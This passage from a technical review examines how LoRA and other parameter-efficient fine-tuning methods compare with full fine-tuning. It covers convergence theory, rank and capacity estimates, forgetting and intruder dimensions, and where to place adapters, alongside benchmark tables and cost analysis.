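They concluded that one step can be enough on small tasks such as CoLA and MRPC, but it probably isn't enough on these two. The scores after one full step, 69.13 per cent on CoLA and 68.38 per cent on MRPC, are exactly what a model would get by always giving the more common answer. In the public validation sets, 721 of the 1,043 CoLA sentences are acceptable and 279 of the 408 MRPC pairs are paraphrases. One step does improve the score on QNLI, whose two answers are about equally common, but by far less than training does.

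Trained LoRA also scored 68.38 per cent on MRPC, so the baseline seems to have learned nothing there. A run still stuck near the saddle would give this result, which would fit the theory. But a longer run or another learning rate might have let it escape, since Yao and colleagues got 85 per cent on the same task with rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa. LoRA-One's 19-point lead on MRPC is therefore a lead over a failed run.

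The tests on LLaMA 2-7B are more convincing, because the baseline works. The table gives means over five runs at rank 8, after training on 100,000 mathematics problems, a set of general instructions, or 100,000 coding examples. LoRA-GA (Wang, Yu and Li, 2024) also starts from singular vectors of the first gradient.

| Test | LoRA | LoRA-GA | LoRA-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | 59.26% | 56.44% | 60.44% |
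| GSM8K, eight worked examples in the prompt | 53.36% | 46.07% | 55.88% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.73% | 45.15% | 47.24% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 25.85% | 26.95% | 28.66% |

LoRA-One scored between 1.2 and 2.8 points higher than LoRA. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 2.8 points on that test is between four and five problems, and LoRA's standard deviation between runs there was 1.75 points. LoRA-One varied less between runs on all four tests. On the mathematics data it took 6 hours 23 minutes, compared with 6 hours 20 minutes for LoRA, and used almost the same memory.

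Zhang and colleagues attribute LoRA-GA's weaker results to its choice of directions. LoRA-GA takes the $r$ leading directions for $A$ and the next $r$ for $B$, but in the linear model the columns of $B$ have to lie in the leading ones. In their toy runs, LoRA-One reached the best solution but LoRA-GA did not.

They also tested the preconditioned version on SST-2 with six learning rates. It did about as well as plain LoRA-One at the best rate, $2\times10^{-4}$, and trained faster or more stably at the other five.

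### When the rank exceeds the square root of the data

The LoRA-One theorems assume a special distribution of inputs. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) allows any data and any architecture, but assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model's output stays linear in the weight change. This is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime, full fine-tuning with a convex loss is a convex problem, but LoRA training is not, because LoRA writes the weight change as a product of two matrices.

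Suppose there are $N$ examples and the model has $K$ outputs. Jang and colleagues proved that training has no spurious local minima, meaning local minima that are not global ones, once

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} > KN .$$

The required rank is about $\sqrt{2KN}$. With 32 examples and two outputs it is 11.

The proof first shows that a local minimum is global if the stacked factors have rank below $r$. In that case, one can rotate the factors until one column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$ are zero. Any small rank-one change can be made by filling in that column and row, so if none lowers the loss, the convex problem is already solved. The proof then considers local minima where the stacked factors have rank $r$. At such a point, a certain symmetric matrix must send $r$ independent vectors to zero, which imposes $r(r+1)/2$ conditions. Only $KN$ numbers in that matrix, one for each output on each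 example, can vary to meet them. If $r(r+1)/2 > KN$, almost no problem has such a point.

Here, "almost no problem" means that the theorem holds with probability one over a tiny random quadratic term that Jang and colleagues add to the loss. Ordinary LoRA has no such term. Applying the theorem about the loss landscape to training also relies on a result that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids saddles, but LoRA's start is only partly random because $B$ is exactly zero.

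The rank is the larger practical problem. For MNLI, which has 392,702 training examples and three possible answers, the condition requires a rank of 1,535, about twice the width of RoBERTa-base. At that rank, the adapter has more parameters than the matrix it modifies.

The theorem does not give a convergence rate. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a linearised RoBERTa-base on 32 examples from each of six text tasks. The runs reached the same training loss, but those with lower ranks took longer, and full fine-tuning was among the fastest. Jang and colleagues suspect that a low rank creates plateaus or saddles that slow training without trapping it.

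Mu and Klabjan report that Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) argued that LoRA reaches a low-rank global minimum with high probability if one exists. In their title, Kim, Kim and Ryu call the alternative failing "loudly". Their analysis goes beyond the kernel regime, but it gives no convergence rate either.

### A rate for every smooth loss

Mu and Klabjan proved a convergence rate for LoRA under weak assumptions. The loss must have a lower bound, and it must be smooth in the full weight matrix, so that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Even then, the loss may not be smooth in the LoRA factors. For example, the second derivative of $\tfrac12(ba-1)^2$ with respect to $b$ is $a^2$, which has no upper limit, so the safe step size shrinks as the factors grow.

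Let $v_t$ be the sum of the squared entries of $A$ and $B$ after $t$ steps, $G_t$ the gradient with respect to the full matrix, and $D$ the starting loss minus its lower bound. Mu and Klabjan set the step size to

$$\eta_t = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{4\sqrt2\,\beta\,(v_t+\lVert G_t\rVert)}\right\}.$$

Each step then lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac14\eta_t g_t^2$, where $g_t$ is the length of the gradient with respect to $A$ and $B$. The total decrease cannot exceed $D$, so

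$$\min_{t<T}\, g_t^2 \le \frac{4D}{\eta_0+\dots+\eta_{T-1}} .$$

They showed that $v_t$ grows at most in proportion to $t$. The step sizes are therefore at least of order $1/t$ and their sum is at least of order $\log T$, which makes the bound of order $1/\log T$. If the factors stay bounded, the step sizes stay above a positive constant, and the bound is of order $1/T$, like that of plain gradient descent on a smooth loss.

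The theorem bounds the smallest squared gradient seen in $T$ steps, not the loss or the gradient at the last step. A small gradient can also mean training is close to a saddle. For example, if $A$ starts tiny and $B$ starts at zero, $g_0$ is tiny before the model has learned anything.

A bound proportional to $1/\log T$ also shrinks extremely slowly. It falls to a tenth of its $T=100$ value only at $T=10^{20}$, while a bound proportional to $1/T$ does so at $T=1{,}000$. No training run behaves like this, so the bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict actual training time.

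The logarithm is not even necessary in the worst case, because it comes from bounding the growth of $v_t$ one step at a time. Let $S$ be the sum of the step sizes so far. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance that the factors travel satisfies

$$\sum_t \eta_t g_t \le \sqrt{\sum_t\eta_t}\;\sqrt{\sum_t\eta_t g_t^2} \le 2\sqrt{DS}.$$

So $v_t$ grows at most in proportion to $S$, and each new step size is at least of order $1/S$. Then $S$ grows at least like $\sqrt T$, and the bound improves to order $1/\sqrt T$ under the same assumptions. The difference is large when $\beta$, $D$ and $v_0$ all equal 1:

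| Guarantee | Steps until the bound is 0.4 | Steps until the bound is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, growth bounded step by step | 1.3 million | about $10^{45}$ |
| LoRA, whole path bounded at once | about 1,700 | about 130,000 |
| Plain gradient descent on the full matrix | 5 | 50 |

The last row uses the standard bound $2\beta D/T$ and concerns the gradient with respect to the full matrix, so its quantity differs from that in the other two rows. These upper bounds do not prove that LoRA is slower, but gradient descent converged more slowly with LoRA than without it in both models that Mu and Klabjan compared.

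Whether the factors keep growing depends on the problem. When Mu and Klabjan trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 features, $v_t$ was still rising after 1,000 epochs, though the loss had levelled off much earlier. In ResNet-18, with adapters on frozen random weights, $v_t$ stopped rising. In both cases, training was faster and more stable with step sizes that shrink as $v_t$ grows. On TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, these step sizes helped only when $A$ started with very small entries. With larger entries, $v_t$ barely changed relative to its size, so the step size was almost constant.

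## How the predictions compare with full fine-tuning in real models

The theory suggests that training fewer parameters should work better when data are scarce, that complex tasks should require training more of them, and that the attention matrices should be a good place to train. Experiments on pretrained models can test these predictions, but a fair test requires tuning both the partial method and full fine-tuning well, and many comparisons do this for only one of them.

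### The learning rate decides many comparisons

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a poor result from running LoRA at the full fine-tuning rate can look like a failure of low-rank training. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports results on composite problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, full fine-tuning solved 20.4 per cent of the problems and rank-32 LoRA solved 4.8 per cent. At four times that rate, two LoRA runs solved 17.4 and 17.8 per cent, which is within the spread of repeated full fine-tuning runs (18.3 ± 3.0).

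Tuning the learning rate had a smaller effect in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), but it still changed which method scored higher. The paper compares the methods on prompt-safety classification with 15 runs each. Full fine-tuning led by about two points at first. After the researchers chose each method's learning rate on validation data, LoRA rose 1.88 points to 84.45 per cent and full fine-tuning fell 0.56 points to 84.07. *AdaMame* (2026) also found a small gap in a single comparison on a 1.5-billion-weight model, with a tenfold higher learning rate for LoRA. On multilingual mathematics, LoRA scored 60.6 per cent and full fine-tuning 59.2.

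The most systematic measurement comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Its researchers swept the learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, regardless of model width. They have no explanation for this, and their attempt at one gives a ratio of $d/(2\alpha)$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and $\alpha=32$. For runs under about 100 steps, the best ratio seemed closer to 15, which fits LoRA's slow start from $B=0$.

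He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and 20 representative variants and found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. With good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

### When the data outgrow the adapter

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics with both methods and tuned the learning rate for each. They used two kinds of data, billions of tokens of raw text and much smaller sets of questions with answers. LoRA adapted the attention and feed-forward matrices alike. The best scores were:

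| Training data | Size | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code | up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Raw mathematical web pages | up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Coding questions and answers | 73 million tokens, repeated | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 103 million tokens, repeated | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

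On raw code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to reach the score full fine-tuning reached after about 4 billion. On the coding questions, LoRA matched full fine-tuning only at rank 256. After four passes through that data, rank 64 scored 41.7 per cent and rank 16 scored 35.8 per cent.

The Thinking Machines experiments explain part of this. The researchers varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and trained for one pass through the Tulu 3 instruction dataset and part of the OpenThoughts 3 reasoning dataset. They compared losses instead of test scores. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed almost the same curve, with the loss falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. At lower ranks, the loss followed this curve for a number of steps that increased with the rank, then kept falling more slowly.

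Thinking Machines Lab attributes the slowdown to limited capacity and offers a rough way to estimate it. Earlier work on synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a language model's loss is typically about 1 bit per token, so an adapter should reach capacity when it has about twice as many training tokens as parameters. In Llama-2-7B, a rank-256 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices has 640 million parameters, so its limit is about 1.3 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues saw a clear ordering by rank emerge on raw code after the first billion tokens.

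The same estimate fails on the coding questions. A rank-64 adapter has 160 million parameters and should have room for 320 million tokens, over four times the size of that dataset, yet it fell eight points short. The estimate covers the space needed to memorise the data, but not how quickly gradient descent fills it.

These results only weakly support the prediction that scarce data favour small trainable sets. LoRA matches full fine-tuning when data are scarce, but it rarely beats it. In the linear model of trace regression, a low-rank fit needed 1/128 as many examples as a fit of the full matrix. No comparable advantage appears in language models, where Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA and full fine-tuning learned equally fast per example. The linear comparison probably overstates the advantage, because least squares does not use the pretrained starting point.

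mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments independently with the model Qwen3-4B and 6,400 supervised examples, and again found a tie with little data and a best learning rate about ten times higher for LoRA.

### Procedures that LoRA did not learn

A harder test comes from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They wrote three customer-service procedures as flowcharts, had a language model generate conversations that follow them, and fine-tuned smaller models on the conversations alone. A second model then played the customer in 200 new conversations, and a judge model scored from 1 to 5 how correctly the assistant followed the procedure:

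| Procedure | Model | Training conversations | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 nodes | Qwen 2.5 3B | 1,912 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Software support, 14 nodes | Qwen3-8B | 6,264 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 nodes | Qwen3-8B | 2,700 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The LoRA models held fluent conversations and nearly always reached an end point, but they skipped decisions along the way. With the 8-billion-weight model, the gap with full fine-tuning was much larger on the more complex procedure, as the theory predicts. Other results fit the theory less well. LoRA came closest to full fine-tuning where training data were most plentiful, which is the reverse of the low-data prediction. Quadrupling the rank barely helped on insurance and hurt performance on travel. Counting bits also doesn't predict that the adapters would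 lack capacity. Even if each travel conversation had 2,000 tokens, the whole set would contain under 4 million tokens, while the smallest adapter tested had 13 million parameters.

Dennis and colleagues subtracted the pretrained weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and found that the best rank-128 approximation kept only 43 to 51 per cent of the squared length of the difference. They concluded that procedures require a high-rank change to the weights. Biderman and colleagues had found similarly high ranks in their own fully fine-tuned models but were more cautious. Adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces much the same spectrum, so a high-rank update may contain a lot that the task doesn't need, and a low-rank solution may exist that full fine-tuning isn't designed to find. The direct test is to truncate the update to rank 128 and score the resulting model, as Li and colleagues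 did with their one-layer transformer.

The training settings could also account for part of the gap. All LoRA runs used one learning rate, $2\times10^{-4}$, and a fixed scale $\alpha/r = 2$, so the higher ranks took larger steps, and this alone might explain why travel scores fell as the rank rose. LoRA's loss on held-out conversations was lowest after three epochs, but the runs lasted 20. The researchers kept the full fine-tuning checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. If they scored the last LoRA checkpoint instead, overfitting affected the LoRA scores.

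In their experiments, rank-32 LoRA reached a lower held-out loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89 per token) but followed the procedure worse. Most tokens in a service conversation are ordinary politeness, so a model can have a low average loss and still get the few tokens that decide the next step wrong. Comparisons by loss, including Thinking Machines Lab's closely matching curves, therefore do not rule out differences in how well the models follow a procedure.

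The evidence therefore supports the prediction that more demanding data need more capacity, most clearly in the rank ordering on code. It has not established whether small adapters fall short because the procedure is complex, or because of the amount of new text or the choice of settings.

### Reinforcement learning needs few parameters

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in this setting, even at rank 1. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen3-8B on the larger and harder DeepMath. With the best learning rate for each run, LoRA at every rank tested improved at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning.

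They had expected this from an argument about information. In the policy-gradient method they used, the update from one answer is the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the average for that problem. Given the current model, the gradient does not depend on which answers are rewarded, so an answer provides information about the reward only through the advantage. That is about 1 bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it could provide at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters.

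The argument shows that a tiny adapter has enough capacity, but only experiments can test whether training will find the right setting. Most of the experiments suggest that it does. mlsquare's reproduction also found that LoRA tied with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a study on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when training on human preferences. In *SRPO* (2026), where a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, a shortfall of about half a problem on that 30-problem mathematics competition.

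The exception is *Hybrid-LoRA* (Zhang, Zhu and Lee, 2026), which trained Qwen-2.5 1.5B on reasoning tasks with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It compared full fine-tuning with mixtures that train a tenth of the weight matrices fully and adapt the rest with rank-16 LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model solved 80.6 per cent of a 500-problem mathematics test. With the matrices chosen by older criteria, three mixtures scored between 75.3 and 77.4 per cent, and one with a new criterion scored 80.2. If rank 1 were always enough, all the mixtures should have matched full fine-tuning. The source of the gap is unclear, because the runs used a single LoRA learning rate, $2.5\times10^{-5}$, which is below the range that Biderman and colleagues found best in supervised training, and the results table has no run with LoRA alone.

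### Attention or feed-forward blocks

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and most of the one-layer theories train only attention because their models contain little else. Yao and colleagues compared the three attention matrices with one another but not with the feed-forward blocks. Thinking Machines Lab ran the missing comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with nearly equal parameter counts:

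| Where LoRA acts | Rank | Parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 256 | 0.25 billion | clearly worse |
| Feed-forward only | 128 | 0.24 billion | much better than attention only |
| Feed-forward only | 256 | 0.49 billion | about as good as both together |
| Both | 256 | 0.70 billion | no clear gain over feed-forward only |

The counts match the model's dimensions only if every configuration also had an adapter on the output layer, so the attention-only runs probably trained slightly more than attention adapters. The same ordering held for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which routes each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and for reinforcement learning on MATH. Biderman and colleagues had found this ordering on coding questions at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

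A possible explanation comes from the kernel view of fine-tuning. Early in training, a step on example $j$ changes the prediction on example $i$ in proportion to $g_i\cdot g_j$, the dot product of the two examples' gradients. Every trained weight adds one term to this product. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feed-forward matrices hold about 81 per cent of a layer's weights. If gradients have a similar size everywhere, adapters on those matrices reproduce most of the effect of full fine-tuning, and adapters on attention alone reproduce about a fifth.

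Some evidence favours training attention, since the criterion in *Hybrid-LoRA* selected mostly attention matrices in the later layers for full training. But a mixture that fully trained all the attention matrices and used LoRA on the feed-forward blocks did worse than the selected mixture (79.2 against 81.6 per cent on the mathematics test, under a related algorithm), although it trained more parameters. The criterion also picks matrices whose LoRA correction has little effect on the loss, which can happen because the task doesn't depend on those matrices.

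The evidence contradicts the idea that attention is the best place to train when learning a new task with LoRA. It doesn't test the theory's firmest claim, though, because the digit-sorting experiments and the fixed-ratio argument concern tasks that need an attention pattern the model has never learned, and none of these large-model experiments isolates such a task.

### Equal scores and unequal forgetting

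Most of the theory concerns only error on the new task, but fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it could already do. Biderman and colleagues measured this as average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science, unrelated to code or mathematics. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5 per cent and the rank-256 LoRA model 61.7. After training on the coding questions, full fine-tuning scored 41.4 and rank-64 LoRA 50.9. Training on mathematics caused about the same amount of forgetting with both methods, and on the mathematics questions full fine-tuning led to slightly more learning for the same amount of forgetting.

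A method that learns less can be expected to forget less, but at rank 256 on the coding questions, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, did not achieve this.

Shuttleworth and three co-authors looked for the cause in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with LoRA and with full fine-tuning until both had equivalent test accuracy, then compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning left the leading singular vectors nearly unchanged. LoRA added new ones unlike any of the originals. They named these new vectors intruder dimensions.

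A rough calculation shows how a low rank can produce intruder dimensions. Suppose both methods make a change to a matrix whose squared singular values sum to $s^2$. If full fine-tuning spreads the change evenly over 1,000 directions, each gets a singular value of $s/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03s$, too small to displace a leading direction. If LoRA puts the whole change into one direction unrelated to the old ones, that direction has a singular value of about $s$ in the new matrix, which can be among the largest. In line with this, intruder dimensions became rarer at high rank, and rank-2048 LoRA on Llama-2-7B had none.

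Shrinking the singular values of the intruder dimensions after training considerably reduced the loss on pretraining text and hardly changed accuracy on the new task, so these dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. Overall, LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, but with some choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate it forgot more, at nearly identical test accuracy. It also tended to do worse than full fine-tuning when trained on several tasks in a row, because intruder dimensions accumulated.

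### What freezing attention protects

*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) explains why freezing the weights that support old abilities often fails to protect those abilities in a transformer. Each block adds its output to a running vector that all later blocks read. If training other weights changes that vector from $x$ to $x+\delta$, a frozen matrix $W$ returns $Wx + W\delta$ instead of $Wx$.

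Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts at a learning rate high enough to cause severe forgetting, and measured old abilities by the worst score on three multiple-choice tests, on which guessing gives about 25 per cent:

| What stays frozen | Worst old-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.7% |
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 26.3% |
| Attention | 35.6% |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 42.6% |
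| Attention and a chosen 35% of feed-forward weights | 50.2% |

All the fine-tuned models recalled about 99 per cent of the new facts. Freezing attention prevented less than a third of the accuracy loss caused by full fine-tuning, because training still changed the feed-forward blocks and everything computed after them.

The choice of feed-forward weights uses a simple estimate. Changing entry $(i,j)$ of a matrix by $\epsilon$ changes output $i$ by $\epsilon x_j$. If $r_i$ measures how strongly the rest of the block amplifies output $i$, the expected squared disturbance is proportional to

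$$r_i^2\;\mathbb E[x_j^2].$$

Freezing the entries with the largest values blocks the most disruptive updates. Computing these values takes only a few short texts and one forward pass. Choosing entries by an older criterion, based on squared gradients, worked equally well.

When a vision transformer learned to recognise three-dimensional shapes with its attention weights frozen, its accuracy on images fell from 72.8 to 9.7 per cent. Freezing the chosen feed-forward weights as well limited the fall to 44.0 per cent. Freezing the whole original network and training new units beside it worked best, keeping accuracy at 72.5 per cent.

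Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, made the opposite choice when they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They trained attention and the module that connects images to text, and froze the feed-forward blocks. Their main method also freezes the 30 per cent of attention outputs that are most active on old tasks. It reached 86.9 per cent accuracy on a new set of questions about icons and kept 98.4 per cent of the old accuracy. A version that froze only 1 per cent of the outputs, and so trained nearly all of the attention weights, reached 82.7 per cent and kept 95.6 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from the choice of which parts of the model to train. When they also trained the feed-forward blocks, old-task scores fell below 30.

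Full fine-tuning left old-task accuracy near zero in this comparison. It also scored 80.2 per cent on the new task, below several of the partial methods, so the run was probably badly tuned, and the size of the drop in old-task accuracy is not a fair measure of full fine-tuning.

Despite their opposite recipes, both studies found that training feed-forward weights harms old abilities. Aguilar's model still lost 22 points when attention was frozen and only the other weights were trained. Attention-only training may therefore protect old abilities better than LoRA on the feed-forward blocks, which learns faster. Nobody has measured both learning speed and the loss of old abilities in one model with well-tuned runs.

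Number formats also affect comparisons of forgetting. Fine-tuning often uses a 16-bit format that rounds small updates away. Aguilar estimated that this discards typical updates to about 35 per cent of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B, which in effect freezes those weights. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aguilar's method kept 5.3 points more than LoRA when both used ordinary rounding, but 4.7 points less when Aguilar's method used a rounding scheme that preserves small updates on average. On Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA learned only 16 per cent of the 150 facts, and lack of capacity is very unlikely to be the reason with so little data.

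### Prompts against full fine-tuning

The evidence on prompts comes from smaller models. *All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt methods on T5-Base and T5-Large, which have 220 and 770 million weights, using six tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One baseline, P-Tuning v2 (2021), trains separate vectors for each layer. The paper's own method, capsule prompt tuning, uses one position per layer and fills it with the average of the current token vectors plus a single trained vector.

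| Method | T5-Base, average score | T5-Large, average score | Total training time on T5-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.85 | 83.60 | not given |
| Prompt tuning | 72.13 | 78.16 | 8.77 |
| P-Tuning v2 | 76.94 | 83.79 | 8.37 |
| Capsule prompt tuning | 77.51 | 84.03 | 1.00 |

The times are multiples of the capsule method's time and include the search for the best prompt length. Plain prompt tuning scores more than five points below full fine-tuning, while per-layer prompts come close to it or match it. In the image experiments of Oymak and colleagues, separate prompts at every layer also did far better than a prompt at the input.

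In both models, the capsule method beat full fine-tuning on the two tasks with the fewest training examples, CB with 250 and COPA with 400, and lost on BoolQ and WiC, which have thousands. On T5-Base it scored 94.2 against 91.3 on CB and 64.3 against 60.0 on COPA. This fits the low-data prediction, but COPA's test set has only 100 questions, so the T5-Base lead there is about four questions. Plain prompt tuning trains fewer parameters than P-Tuning v2 but still lost to full fine-tuning on both small tasks, by 18.5 points on COPA with T5-Large, so the location of the trainable parameters matters as well as their number.

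The attention patterns Liu and co-authors observed do not test the theory of Oymak and colleagues, in which a prompt learns to attend to the relevant input tokens. Trained per-layer prompts in T5-Base attended mostly to one another, which also seems to conflict with the theory. But this method discards the prompt's outputs after every layer, so the prompt vectors serve only as keys and values, as in prefix tuning.

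Liu and co-authors also tuned prompts for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but reported no full fine-tuning scores for them. These results do not show how prompt tuning compares with full fine-tuning in decoder-only language models of the size people now use.

### What training costs

Counting operations makes LoRA look cheap. For an $N\times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning needs $N^2$ multiplications in the forward pass, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and $N^2$ to compute the gradient for the weights. LoRA skips the last part and adds $6Nr$ for its two factors. Its share of the cost of full fine-tuning is

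$$\frac{2N^2+6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac23 + \frac{2r}{N}.$$

By Thinking Machines Lab's count, at a width of 4,096 LoRA needs 67 per cent as many operations per training step as full fine-tuning at rank 16, and 79 per cent at rank 256. The count leaves out the attention computation itself and assumes ideal software. Biderman and colleagues timed standard implementations at a fixed batch size and found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning. Likewise, He and colleagues warn that the adapter's extra operations are noticeable on a single GPU, though LoRA can speed up training across many machines because they send less data to each other.

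The memory saving is more reliable. The rank-128 run in *SRPO* used between 27 and 34 per cent as much GPU memory as full fine-tuning, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

LoRA can need so many more steps than full fine-tuning that it uses more computation overall, even if each step takes less. On raw code, rank-256 LoRA needed five times as many tokens as full fine-tuning to reach the same score, so even by the count that favours LoRA it used about four times the computation. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's loss fell behind that of full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, by an amount that did not depend on the rank. The researchers attribute this to the product form $BA$. That fits the theory, in which the product makes the start slow and, in the model of Nwemadji and colleagues, the delay is the same at every rank. But with small batches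 and a suitable learning rate, LoRA's loss curves began much like those of full fine-tuning, so a long search phase does not seem to be typical of large models.

Most of the computation in prompt tuning goes into searching for a good prompt length. A prompt has very few parameters, but computing their gradient still requires backpropagation through the frozen model's layers, so by the same count a step takes about two thirds as much computation as a full fine-tuning step. If all runs are equally long, trying two lengths takes more computation than one full fine-tuning run, and trying eight takes more than five times as much. Full fine-tuning also needs a search, over learning rates, but Liu and co-authors did not time it, so the total computation of the two methods has not been compared.
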